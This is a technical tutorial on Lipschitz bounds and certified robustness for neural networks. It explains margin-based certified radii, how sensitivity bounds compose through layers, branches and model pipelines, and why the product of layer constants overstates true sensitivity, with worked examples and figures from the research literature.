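# Composing Lipschitz and certified robustness bounds across network layers and model pipelines

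## Lipschitz constants, margins and certified radii

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. In machine learning, researchers use it to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's decision. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the size of change it covers is the certified radius. When a system applies several functions in sequence, the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole system. This bound is often far too high, and much of the research aims to lower it.

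Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gets them wrong. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range. The model's score on VQAv2, a standard set of such questions, fell from 76.4 to 36.3. Doubling the permitted change lowered it only a little further, to 30.3. They also found that the difference between the model's internal activations on clean and altered images grew layer by layer through the image encoder and persisted in the language model that follows.

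Testing cannot rule this out, because it covers only the changes somebody tried. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker because harmful perturbations rarely occur by chance, even though they are easy to compute, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. They also describe a pattern in which researchers show that a new defence withstands the known attacks, and other researchers then weaken it with a stronger or merely better-tuned attack. A certificate covers every change up to its radius, including those nobody has tried.

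### Distance and sensitivity

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, and a perturbation δ is a second list added to the first. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d². The l-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring sign. The limit of 2/255 in the LLaVA attack is an l-infinity limit, so every pixel value may change by up to 2/255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 2/255 gives an l-infinity distance of about 0.008 but an l2 distance of 0.43. A radius therefore means little unless its norm is stated. Neither norm measures how much an image's meaning changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by three pixels leaves it looking much the same but can produce a large distance in both norms.

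Once the norm is fixed, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and z. This is the global constant. A local constant has to satisfy the inequality only for inputs in some stated region, such as a ball around one image. The function x² has no global constant, because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 its local constant is 2. Something similar happens in language models. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain that dot-product self-attention, the operation at the core of these models, has local constants but no global one, since its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

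A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed offset. The outputs for two inputs x and z differ by W(x − z), because the offset cancels. The layer's l2 constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, which is called the spectral norm of W and equals its largest singular value. A matrix that triples lengths in one direction and halves them in the perpendicular direction has spectral norm 3. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Parseval Networks* that for other norms, the constant is the corresponding matrix norm. For l-infinity, this is the largest row sum of absolute weights.

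Between linear layers, many networks apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU preserves the distance between two positive numbers and reduces the distance between two negative numbers to zero. If the numbers have opposite signs, it shrinks the distance by moving the negative one up to zero. Because ReLU never increases a distance and sometimes preserves it, its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Luo and colleagues list a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, another common activation function.

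### Bounds, soundness and tightness

Single layers are easy to analyse, but Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that computing a whole network's exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, people use a Lipschitz bound, which is any proven upper limit on the constant. The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' constants. A bound can be correct even when it is wrong as the constant. For example, the sigmoid function's constant is 1/4, but Luo and colleagues found that earlier literature had put it at 1, which is a valid bound but four times too large.

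Underestimating the Lipschitz constant L is dangerous. Certified radii are computed by dividing by L, so an overestimate makes the radius needlessly small, while an underestimate gives a false guarantee. Code can easily underestimate L. The power method, a standard iterative way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-workers found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks, while formally checking a certifier for it. In one demonstration, the certificates covered 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

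A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose decision can change within the radius. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) takes the terms soundness and completeness from logic, where a sound method proves only true statements and a complete one can prove every true statement. Lipschitz bounds are normally sound but not complete, so when a certificate falls short of the required radius, the network may be fragile or the bound may simply be loose. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of the field, identifies complete verification as NP-complete and as the main obstacle to verifying networks of ordinary size. It also includes methods that may fail with a small stated probability, such as randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

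A bound is tight when it lies close to the true value. A sound bound need not be tight, since a program that returned a radius of zero for every input would be sound but useless.

### The margin certificate

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The decision jumps from one class to another at a boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The constant refers instead to the scores, before any final step converts them to probabilities. The margin, M, is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the l2 relation between margin and certified radius that most later work uses.

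Suppose a perturbation δ changes the leading score by a and some rival's score by b. These are two entries in the overall change of the score vector, so a² + b² cannot exceed the squared length of that change, which is at most L²‖δ‖². The rival gains b − a on the leader. For a given value of a² + b², this gain is greatest when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and therefore

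b − a ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖.

The rival started at least M behind. It cannot catch up while √2 · L‖δ‖ is smaller than M, and the same holds for every other class. The decision is safe against all perturbations shorter than

certified radius = M / (√2 · L).

If a network has L = 10 and its two highest scores on an image are 3.0 and 1.0, the margin is 2.0 and the certified radius is 2.0 / (√2 × 10), or about 0.141. The smallest change in scores that produces a tie lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, so that both equal 2.0. This change has length √2, about 1.414. Because the network magnifies distances at most tenfold, the input must change by at least 0.141 to produce it.

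In l-infinity the √2 becomes 2, because both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖ at once. The radius is then M / (2L), where L must be measured in l-infinity and is generally a different number. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives the inequality for every such norm and shows that it is tight, because for some functions with constant L, a perturbation of exactly the certified size makes the two scores equal. M and L alone therefore cannot certify a larger radius, which would require a lower L or more detailed knowledge of the network.

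One such detail, the weights of a linear last layer, takes little computation to use. The gap between the top class's score and a rival's depends on those weights only through the difference between the two classes' rows. Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply the length of that difference by a Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers, which gives a separate Lipschitz bound on the gap for each rival. The resulting radius is never smaller than the one from the general formula, which uses the last layer's spectral norm instead. They used these per-rival bounds in their experiments.

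Those experiments also indicate why certified radii fall short of the distances at which attacks succeed. On a small network with ordinary training, the bound was about 39.9 times the estimated true global constant. Replacing the global constant with a local one would have gained a further factor of only 1.13. The remaining factor of 1.82 separated the radius implied by the local constant from the smallest perturbation found with DeepFool, an attack algorithm. The split between the factors is approximate, because the constants were estimated from the steepest slopes found and may be too low. The overall gap is clearer, since the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median successful attack needed a perturbation of 0.97. Training the same kind of network to have large margins relative to its bound reduced the three factors to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. It also raised the median certified radius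 to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation needed to attack the first network.

### Only the ratio counts

The radius depends on M and L only through their ratio. Multiplying every score by 5 makes both the margin and the Lipschitz constant five times larger, so the radius doesn't change. Béthune and colleagues use this to show that any network with a finite constant L can be rescaled to have constant 1 by dividing all its scores by L. The rescaled network makes the same decisions, so its accuracy and robustness are unchanged. In the example above, the scores become 0.3 and 0.1, the margin becomes 0.2, and the radius is 0.2 / 1.414, which is again 0.141.

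Neither a margin nor a Lipschitz constant is therefore very informative on its own. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same small photograph. A conventional network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance.

Scale does matter during training because the usual loss functions depend on the absolute size of the scores. Practitioners often divide scores by a tunable "temperature" before computing the loss, and *LiST* (2026) states that dividing by a temperature τ is the same as multiplying L by 1/τ. The choice of temperature can lead training to a different network with a better ratio of margin to L, but rescaling a finished network cannot improve that ratio.

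### Stable is not the same as correct

The derivation does not use the true label. If a network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence, a certificate guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and its decisions are stable at any radius.

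For this reason researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated radius. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 500 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.1. Its certified robust accuracy at 0.1 is 50%, since certificates for misclassified images don't count. The true share of images that are both correct and robust may be higher, because some certificates fall short only when the bound is loose. Attacks give an upper bound on this share. If an attacker can flip 200 of the 800 correct decisions within the same radius, the true share is between 50% and 60%. Li and colleagues likewise say that attacks overestimate robustness and verification underestimates it.

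### From layers to pipelines

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and in the same paper they bounded a network layer by layer. They treated the network as a sequence of operators, each applied to the output of the one before, and bounded how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. They noted that ReLU never amplifies a change, and computed the bounds for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The bounds were large, but they cautioned that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit this analysis with the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant that they know of.

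A pipeline of models is the same construction with whole models in place of layers. Each component is called a stage, and it can be an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, a retriever that looks up documents, a language model, or a rule that turns a score into an action. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) describes a simple two-stage pipeline, an encoder followed by a classifier whose certificate applies to the encoder's output. The gain of a stage is its Lipschitz bound on the region of inputs where it will operate. The definition specifies a region because some stages, including any with standard self-attention, have no finite bound over all inputs.

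A stage's gain also depends on how distance is measured for its inputs and its outputs, and adjacent stages must use the same distance for the data passed between them. A norm works for lists of numbers. Text needs a different distance, and Brau and colleagues cite work by Abad Rocamora and co-workers that adapts edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions separating two strings. With that distance, a certified radius is a number of edits to the input.

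## How sensitivity bounds multiply along a chain

Suppose a function f passes its output to another function g, and both have finite Lipschitz constants, written Lip(f) and Lip(g). For any two inputs x and z,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(z))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖f(x) − f(z)‖

≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) · ‖x − z‖.

The first line applies the definition of Lip(g) to the points f(x) and f(z), and the second applies the definition of Lip(f) to x and z. The constant of "g after f" is therefore at most Lip(g) × Lip(f), and each further function in the chain multiplies the bound by its own constant. The proof also works with upper bounds in place of exact constants, so one can bound each layer or model separately and multiply the results. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, warn that the product can be larger than the chain's smallest constant, even when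 each factor is the smallest for its own function. For example, g may shrink the changes that f enlarges.

When the constants are local, g's bound has to hold at every point that f can output. For example, if f(x) = 3x for x between −1 and 1, and g(y) = y², then the outputs of f run from −3 to 3. Squaring has a local constant of 6 on that interval, so the bound for the chain is 3 × 6 = 18. This bound is exact here, since g(f(x)) = 9x² has a slope of 18 at x = 1. Using squaring's constant for the interval from −1 to 1, which is 2, would give a false bound of 6.

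Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues deal with this in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, where they analyse a network that generates images followed by one that classifies them. Their algorithm starts from a box-shaped region of generator inputs and computes a second box that contains every image the generator can produce from that region. It then bounds the classifier's Lipschitz constant only on the second box.

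### Branches and skip connections

Many networks are not simple chains. If two functions read the same input and the network adds their outputs, the constants add too:

Lip(f + g) ≤ Lip(f) + Lip(g).

When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most the sum of the branches' constants. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the size of the change in the sum is at most the combined size of the two separate changes. If the network averages the outputs instead, the bound is the average of the two constants.

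A network can also concatenate the outputs of branches f and g into one longer list. In l2 the bound is then √(Lip(f)² + Lip(g)²), which Tsuzuku and colleagues use alongside the product and sum rules. Branches with constants 3 and 4 give 5. The same constants would give 4 in l-infinity, where only the largest entry counts, and 7 in l1, which adds up the absolute changes. The l2 bound also drops to 4 if the branches read separate inputs, such as an image and a caption, because a perturbation of a given total length cannot have that full length in both inputs.

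Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + h(x). The path that carries x unchanged has constant 1, and the sum rule gives a bound of 1 + Lip(h). Usually h consists of several layers, whose constants multiply before the 1 is added. If h has two layers, each with a constant of 1.5, the bound for the block is 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25.

Even if h never enlarges a distance, the bound for the residual block x + h(x) is 2, and the bound for a chain of 20 such blocks is 2²⁰, or about a million. The factor of 2 can't be lowered if we know only that Lip(h) = 1, because h could be the identity, and the block would then double its input. But if h(x) = −x, which also has constant 1, the block outputs zero for every input.

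Luo and colleagues extend these rules to any loop-free network that adds its branches together. To get the bound, they list every path from input to output, multiply the constants along each path and add the products. Two residual blocks whose inner functions have constants a and b contain four paths, so the bound is 1 + a + b + ab.

Luo and colleagues caution that the number of paths can make this bound quite loose. They recommend splitting the network at modules that every path passes through and multiplying the bounds for the pieces, which they describe as giving a significantly tighter result. Splitting lowers the bound only when a method other than summing over paths gives a lower bound for one of the pieces. If each piece's bound is itself a sum over paths, the product equals the original bound, which for the two residual blocks is (1 + a)(1 + b).

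### Errors that arise inside the chain

So far the stages have been exact and only the input has changed. Real stages also introduce their own errors, for instance when a compressed model replaces the original or a computer rounds a number. Let L_k be stage k's gain, and let ε_k be the maximum distance between its actual and ideal outputs for the same input. Let e_k be the distance between the outputs of the real and ideal chains after stage k.

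Stage k receives an input that is already off by e_{k−1}. It magnifies this discrepancy by at most L_k and adds at most ε_k:

e_k ≤ L_k · e_{k−1} + ε_k.

Applying this from the first stage to the last, with e_0 = 0, gives

e_n ≤ ε_1 · L_2 · L_3 ⋯ L_n + ε_2 · L_3 ⋯ L_n + … + ε_n.

The final error is at most the sum of each stage's own error times the gains of all later stages. For three stages with gains of 2, 3 and 1.5, the calculation looks like this:

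| Stage | Gain | Own error | Product of later gains | Contribution to final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1 (no later stage) | 0.010 |

The total is 0.085. Stage 1's gain of 2 doesn't affect it because the input to that stage has no error. An input perturbation of 0.01 would pass through all three stages and add at most 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.09, raising the total to 0.175. Early errors add more to the total because later stages amplify them. Stages 1 and 3 introduce errors of the same size, but halving the error in stage 1 would reduce the total by 0.0225, compared with 0.005 for stage 3.

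*Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives the same formula for learned stages that replace exact ones. The bound is zero if every stage is exact, however large the gains. If every later stage has a gain of at least c, each one multiplies the bound on an early error by at least c.

When no gain exceeds 1, the total error is at most the sum of the stages' errors. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) includes this case in an analysis of AI agents that review biomedical literature, where the distances are between distributions of outputs rather than single outputs. It also covers replacing several consecutive stages at once. The difference at the end of the pipeline is then at most the difference at the end of the replaced block multiplied by the gains of the stages after it.

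The inputs on which the errors must be measured depend on which stage's gain L_k represents. If L_k is the gain of the ideal stage, ε_k must bound the error on the slightly wrong inputs that the real stage receives, but if L_k is the gain of the real stage, ε_k only needs to bound the error on the inputs that the ideal chain would produce. Andric (2025) uses the second approach in the *BlockCert* proof and also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

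Andric then tried the formula on TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small language model with 22 residual blocks. Andric replaced blocks with re-implementations that used the same weights, so that only numerical differences remained. The largest error for each of five selected blocks, measured on ten test prompts, ranged from about 0.002 to 0.041. With re-implemented blocks in the model, the largest error at any layer was about 2.13.

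The Lipschitz bounds for the same five blocks ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. Multiplying the first block's error of 0.002 by the bounds of the other four gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁸. Andric acknowledges that the formula's result is many orders of magnitude above the measured error. The result also isn't a guarantee for all inputs, because the block errors come from a handful of prompts.

In another test, Andric altered block 15, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal state by up to 42.23. The six remaining blocks together amplified the change only about tenfold.

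### Matching distances at each interface

Adjacent stages must use the same distance because, in the proof, ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ is both the distance between f's outputs and the distance between g's inputs. If the stages use different norms, one has to convert between them before multiplying the constants.

For a list v of d numbers, the l2 and l-infinity norms are related by

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞.

The left side holds because the square of the largest entry is one of the terms under the root in the l2 norm. The right side holds because none of the d squares exceeds the largest one. If f's bound is in l2 and g's is in l-infinity, f's bound can therefore be used unchanged. Converting in the opposite direction requires multiplying the bound by √d, because the l2 norm is √d times the l-infinity norm when all entries are the same size. This is how an l-infinity change of 0.008 in 3,072 pixel values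 became an l2 change of 0.43, since √3,072 is about 55.

Suppose an encoder has an l-infinity gain of 2 and outputs 1,024 numbers, and the next stage has an l2 gain of 3. The l2 change in the final output is then at most 2 × 32 × 3 = 192 times the l-infinity change in the input, rather than 6 times, because converting the encoder's l-infinity bound to an l2 bound adds a factor of √1,024 = 32. A chain that mixes norms carelessly can add a factor like this at several interfaces.

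Computing a gain directly from one norm to the other sometimes avoids the penalty. Luo and colleagues define such constants, with one norm for the input and another for the output. If the stage after the encoder multiplies one of the 1,024 numbers by 3 and ignores the rest, its gain from l-infinity to l2 is 3. The bound for the pair is then 6, with no penalty.

### What survives composition

Two Lipschitz bounds combine into another Lipschitz bound, which can then be combined with the bounds of further layers or models. Robustness certificates do not combine this way, because a certificate guarantees only that the top class stays the same within its radius. The scores can still change by any amount that preserves the top class, and the certificate does not cover inputs outside the radius.

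A classifier might give an image a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian", with a certificate proving that "pedestrian" will remain the top class under any perturbation up to 0.1. The next stage applies the brakes if the pedestrian score is above 0.8. A perturbation of 0.05 could lower the score to 0.6 while leaving "pedestrian" on top, so the car would not brake even though the certificate is correct.

A second certificate, for the braking stage, might show that the braking decision is stable as long as the scores stay within 0.05 of their original values. The classifier's certificate doesn't guarantee that they will, but the classifier's gain can. If the gain is 2, input perturbations below 0.025 move the scores by less than 0.05, so the braking decision cannot change.

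An exception occurs when the classifier passes on only its chosen label, because the later stages then receive the same label throughout the certified radius. If those stages are deterministic and receive no other information about the image, the pipeline's output cannot change within that radius, however sensitive they are.

Mangal and colleagues make a similar distinction. Ordinary local robustness restricts the outputs for inputs near one chosen point, while a local Lipschitz bound applies to every pair of inputs in the region. They consider the Lipschitz property more natural but harder to prove, partly because most established verification methods check one run of a program at a time rather than comparing two.

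### The same rules for programs

Programming-language researchers have worked out similar rules for ordinary software. In *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, Reed and Pierce (2010) designed a language whose type checker tracks a bound on each function's Lipschitz constant, which they call its sensitivity. They designed it for differential privacy, which protects individuals in published statistics by adding random noise. The required noise is proportional to the query's sensitivity. Counting the patients over 40 in a hospital database has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1.

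Each type in the language has its own distance. A pair of numbers can have a type whose distance adds the changes in the two numbers, or one whose distance takes the larger change. Copying a number into a pair, x → (x, x), has sensitivity 2 under the first distance and 1 under the second. Reed and Pierce describe the type checker as effectively counting how often a program uses each input. Their main theorem is that if a program has sensitivities r₁, r₂, … to its inputs, and those inputs change by s₁, s₂, …, the output changes by at most r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + ….

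Kellison and Hsu (2024), in *Numerical Fuzz*, extended the idea to the rounding errors that arise inside a program. They measure the distance between two numbers by the logarithm of their ratio. Squaring has no global Lipschitz constant in ordinary distance, but in this one its constant is 2, since a number 1% too large has a square about 2% too large. In their example, a program computes a fourth power by squaring twice, rounding each time. If each rounding adds an error of at most u, the second squaring doubles the first error and the second rounding adds another u, for a total of at most 3u. This is the internal-error formula with two stages of gain 2. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes combining sensitivity with local rounding errors as a well-established method in numerical analysis.

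To bound the sensitivity of an if-then-else statement, we must also check that the output doesn't jump where the program switches branches. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) consider a program that returns x/2 if x is greater than 2, and −5x + 11 otherwise. The branches have Lipschitz constants of 1/2 and 5. Both give 1 at x = 2, so the output doesn't jump there, and the whole program has constant 5.

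Replacing the 11 with 12 leaves each branch's constant unchanged, but the program now returns 2 when x is exactly 2 and roughly 1 when x is slightly larger. Inputs that are arbitrarily close together can therefore give outputs about 1 apart, so the program has no finite Lipschitz constant. This can't be detected from the branch constants alone, so a separate proof has to show that the branches agree wherever a small change could switch between them.

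Chaudhuri and colleagues built a mostly automatic tool that first looks for this proof and then bounds the constants. For consecutive pieces of a program, it multiplies matrices that hold a separate constant for each pair of input and output variables. They tested it on 13 standard algorithms, all continuous, and it proved continuity for 11 and found the best possible Lipschitz constant for nine of those. For the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm on a graph with N edges, it certified a constant of N², although the true constant is N. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* later presented a set of proof rules that includes theirs as a special case.

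Reed and Pierce's type system cannot check that branches agree. A test of whether a number is greater than zero has no finite sensitivity in their language, because the distance between "true" and "false" is infinite. They can still handle sorting, which depends on comparisons, by building in an operation that takes two numbers and returns them in order. Its sensitivity is 1, because it changes between swapping and not swapping only where the two numbers are equal, and swapping equal numbers doesn't change the output.

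Whether a finite constant exists can also depend on which output the next stage uses. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that when every edge length in a graph changes by at most some amount, the length of the shortest path changes by at most N times that amount, where N is the number of edges in the graph. But the route can change completely after a small change in edge lengths, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A retriever in a model pipeline has the same problem if it passes on only the best-matching document, even when its matching scores vary smoothly with the query.

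## Why the product overstates the true sensitivity

Even when every stage has a finite constant, multiplying the constants usually gives a number far above the true sensitivity, as the TinyLlama test showed. The product is exact only if every layer stretches a single perturbation, at a single input, by that layer's maximum factor.

Consider a network of linear layers with ReLUs between them. At a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its number through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as no neuron switches, the network acts on small perturbations as one matrix. For three linear layers this matrix is

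J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. J(x) is the Jacobian, which holds the slope of every output with respect to every input. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm that J(x) reaches at any input. The product bound takes the spectral norms of W₁, W₂ and W₃ separately and multiplies them.

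The product equals the true sensitivity only if a perturbation starts in the direction that W₁ stretches most, the ReLUs pass the result on in the direction that W₂ stretches most, and so on to the last layer. Virmaux and Scaman derive this condition in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. They add that activations can turn one direction into another only to a limited extent, so in practice the directions tend not to line up.

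### Misaligned directions

The matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while diag(0.5, 2) does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound for applying both in sequence is 4. But the second matrix undoes the first, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs have a product bound of 4¹⁰, about 1.05 million, and still return every input unchanged. The product bound of 4 would be exact if diag(2, 0.5) were applied twice, because both steps would double the same coordinate.

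With purely linear layers, we could avoid the overestimate by multiplying the matrices first and taking the norm of the result. ReLUs prevent this because D₁ and D₂ change with the input. They don't remove the overestimate either, since placing a ReLU between the two matrices above gives ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is also 1.

Real networks can contain the same pattern. Dividing a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it can raise the product bound. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten to have an arbitrarily large product bound without changing its outputs. The bound therefore depends partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network uses. They also searched for the scaling with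 the smallest product, which lowered the bound for a three-layer network trained on MNIST from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method, which analyses layers jointly, reached 17.88 in almost five minutes.

Virmaux and Scaman calculate how much misalignment inflates the product when each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other and these directions are independent across layers. The inflation depends on the overlap between the direction leaving one layer and the direction the next layer stretches most. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero. ReLUs can increase it by switching off coordinates on which the two directions have opposite signs. With the best choice of coordinates, the overlap approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. Each activation layer therefore makes the product at least about three times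 too large, and the bound for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers is about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large. This is an idealised case, because in trained networks the directions are not independent and the other directions also matter.

### Activations that cannot all be on together

The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is a two-layer network. The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two neurons' outputs. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. But the true Lipschitz constant is 1, because exactly one neuron is active for any nonzero x.

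The bound is loose because the two neurons are never on at once, not because their slopes have opposite signs. Subtracting the neurons instead of adding them gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The product bound is still 2 and the true constant is still 1, but now the slopes have the same sign, so the total slope would be 2 if both neurons could be on at once.

The conflict can also arise between layers. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, one neuron computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but the true Lipschitz constant is zero because y is never negative and z is therefore always zero.

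### Worst cases at different inputs

Each factor in the product is a maximum over all inputs to that stage, and different inputs to the pipeline may produce these maxima. Suppose f(x) is 3x for negative x and x otherwise, while g(y) is y for negative y and 3y otherwise. Both have constant 3, so the product bound is 9. But f is steep only for negative numbers and g only for positive ones, so g(f(x)) = 3x everywhere and the true constant is 3. Similarly, in a pipeline of models, an encoder might be most sensitive on dark photographs and the classifier after it on encodings of bright ones.

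The biases largely determine where each neuron is steepest, but the product bound does not depend on them. The function sin(x) + sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 2, equal to its product bound. Adding a bias of π to the second neuron gives sin(x) + sin(x + π), which is zero for every x, but the bound is still 2. Kuang and colleagues prove a similar result by constructing ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer in which changing only the biases moves the true constant from zero to a value proportional to the number of hidden neurons, while the product bound stays proportional to that number. Semidefinite methods that ignore biases have the same limitation.

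### How slack compounds

The overestimates from each layer multiply, just as the Lipschitz constants do. If the product overstates the true sensitivity by a factor of 1.5 per layer, the total factor is about 58 after 10 layers and about 3,300 after 20. At 1.1 per layer, it is only about 6.7 after 20.

The certified radius is M / (√2 · L), so overstating L shrinks the radius by the same factor. The earlier example network, with a margin of 2.0 and a constant of 10, had a radius of 0.141. With a bound 3,300 times too large, the radius is about 0.00004. The smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is one step in one pixel value, or 1/255 ≈ 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 90 times the radius, so the certificate, though valid, covers no other image that such a file could store.

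In networks with random weights, the product bound can grow much faster with depth than the true Lipschitz constant. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) study a variant of He initialisation, a common way to set weights before training. This variant scales the weights so that a layer and its ReLUs preserve the length of a signal on average. For very wide networks without biases, they prove that the true l2 constant is, with high probability, √(d · ln(eL)) up to a fixed factor, where d is the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to 21 only doubles this expression, but it multiplies the product bound by about a billion. The bound grows this fast because it multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, which measure the most each matrix can stretch a signal rather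 than the average. For a large square matrix with these weights, the spectral norm is close to 2√2, or about 2.8.

### Measured gaps

Researchers usually cannot compute the true Lipschitz constant of a large network, so they bound it from below and above. For the lower bound, they compute the Jacobian at many data points and take the largest spectral norm. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

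Virmaux and Scaman made this comparison for networks of increasing depth. Some were fully connected networks with only two inputs, so a grid search over the input space could find the constant almost exactly. The others were convolutional networks trained on MNIST, for which simulated annealing, a randomised search, gave only a lower bound.

| Layers | Fully connected: product bound | Grid search | Ratio | Convolutional: product bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
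|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 280 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,130 | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 |

The ratio of 1,130 for the deepest fully connected network corresponds to a factor of about 2 per layer. The ratios for the convolutional networks are less certain because the search probably missed the steepest inputs, so the true constants may be higher than the ones it found.

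The gap is much wider on larger networks. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports upper and lower bounds about 40 orders of magnitude apart for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, measured on 200,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet. Even before training, the product bound was around 10²⁷.

A gap this size doesn't show which of the two bounds is loose, since sampling may miss the worst inputs. Khromov and Singh tested this on the smaller ResNet-18 by blending the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms into a million new images. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. They also trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data, where they could sample a million points across the whole input square. The lower bound was 135.8 from the training data and 144.2 from the dense sample, while the product bound was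 389.1. The function was steepest near the decision boundary, and the training points lay close enough to it to capture this steepness.

This is good evidence that the product's overestimate accounts for nearly all of the gap, at least for inputs resembling the data. It is weaker evidence about the global constant, which also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compared both kinds of bound with exact values. They tested networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. On regions where each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the product bound was on average about 3.1 times the exact local constant, and the largest gradient at randomly chosen test points was 42% below it. On networks trained on synthetic data, the product bound was about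 11 times the exact constant, and the sampled value was 33% below it. Part of the product bound's excess comes from converting between norms, which added a factor of √d, and from comparing a global bound with a local constant. They also found that the estimation methods' errors grew during training. Khromov and Singh similarly found that the upper and lower bounds for a fully connected network started close together and quickly diverged.

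Training can tighten the bound despite these two results. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for large margins relative to the bound, the overestimate fell from about 39.9 to 1.42.

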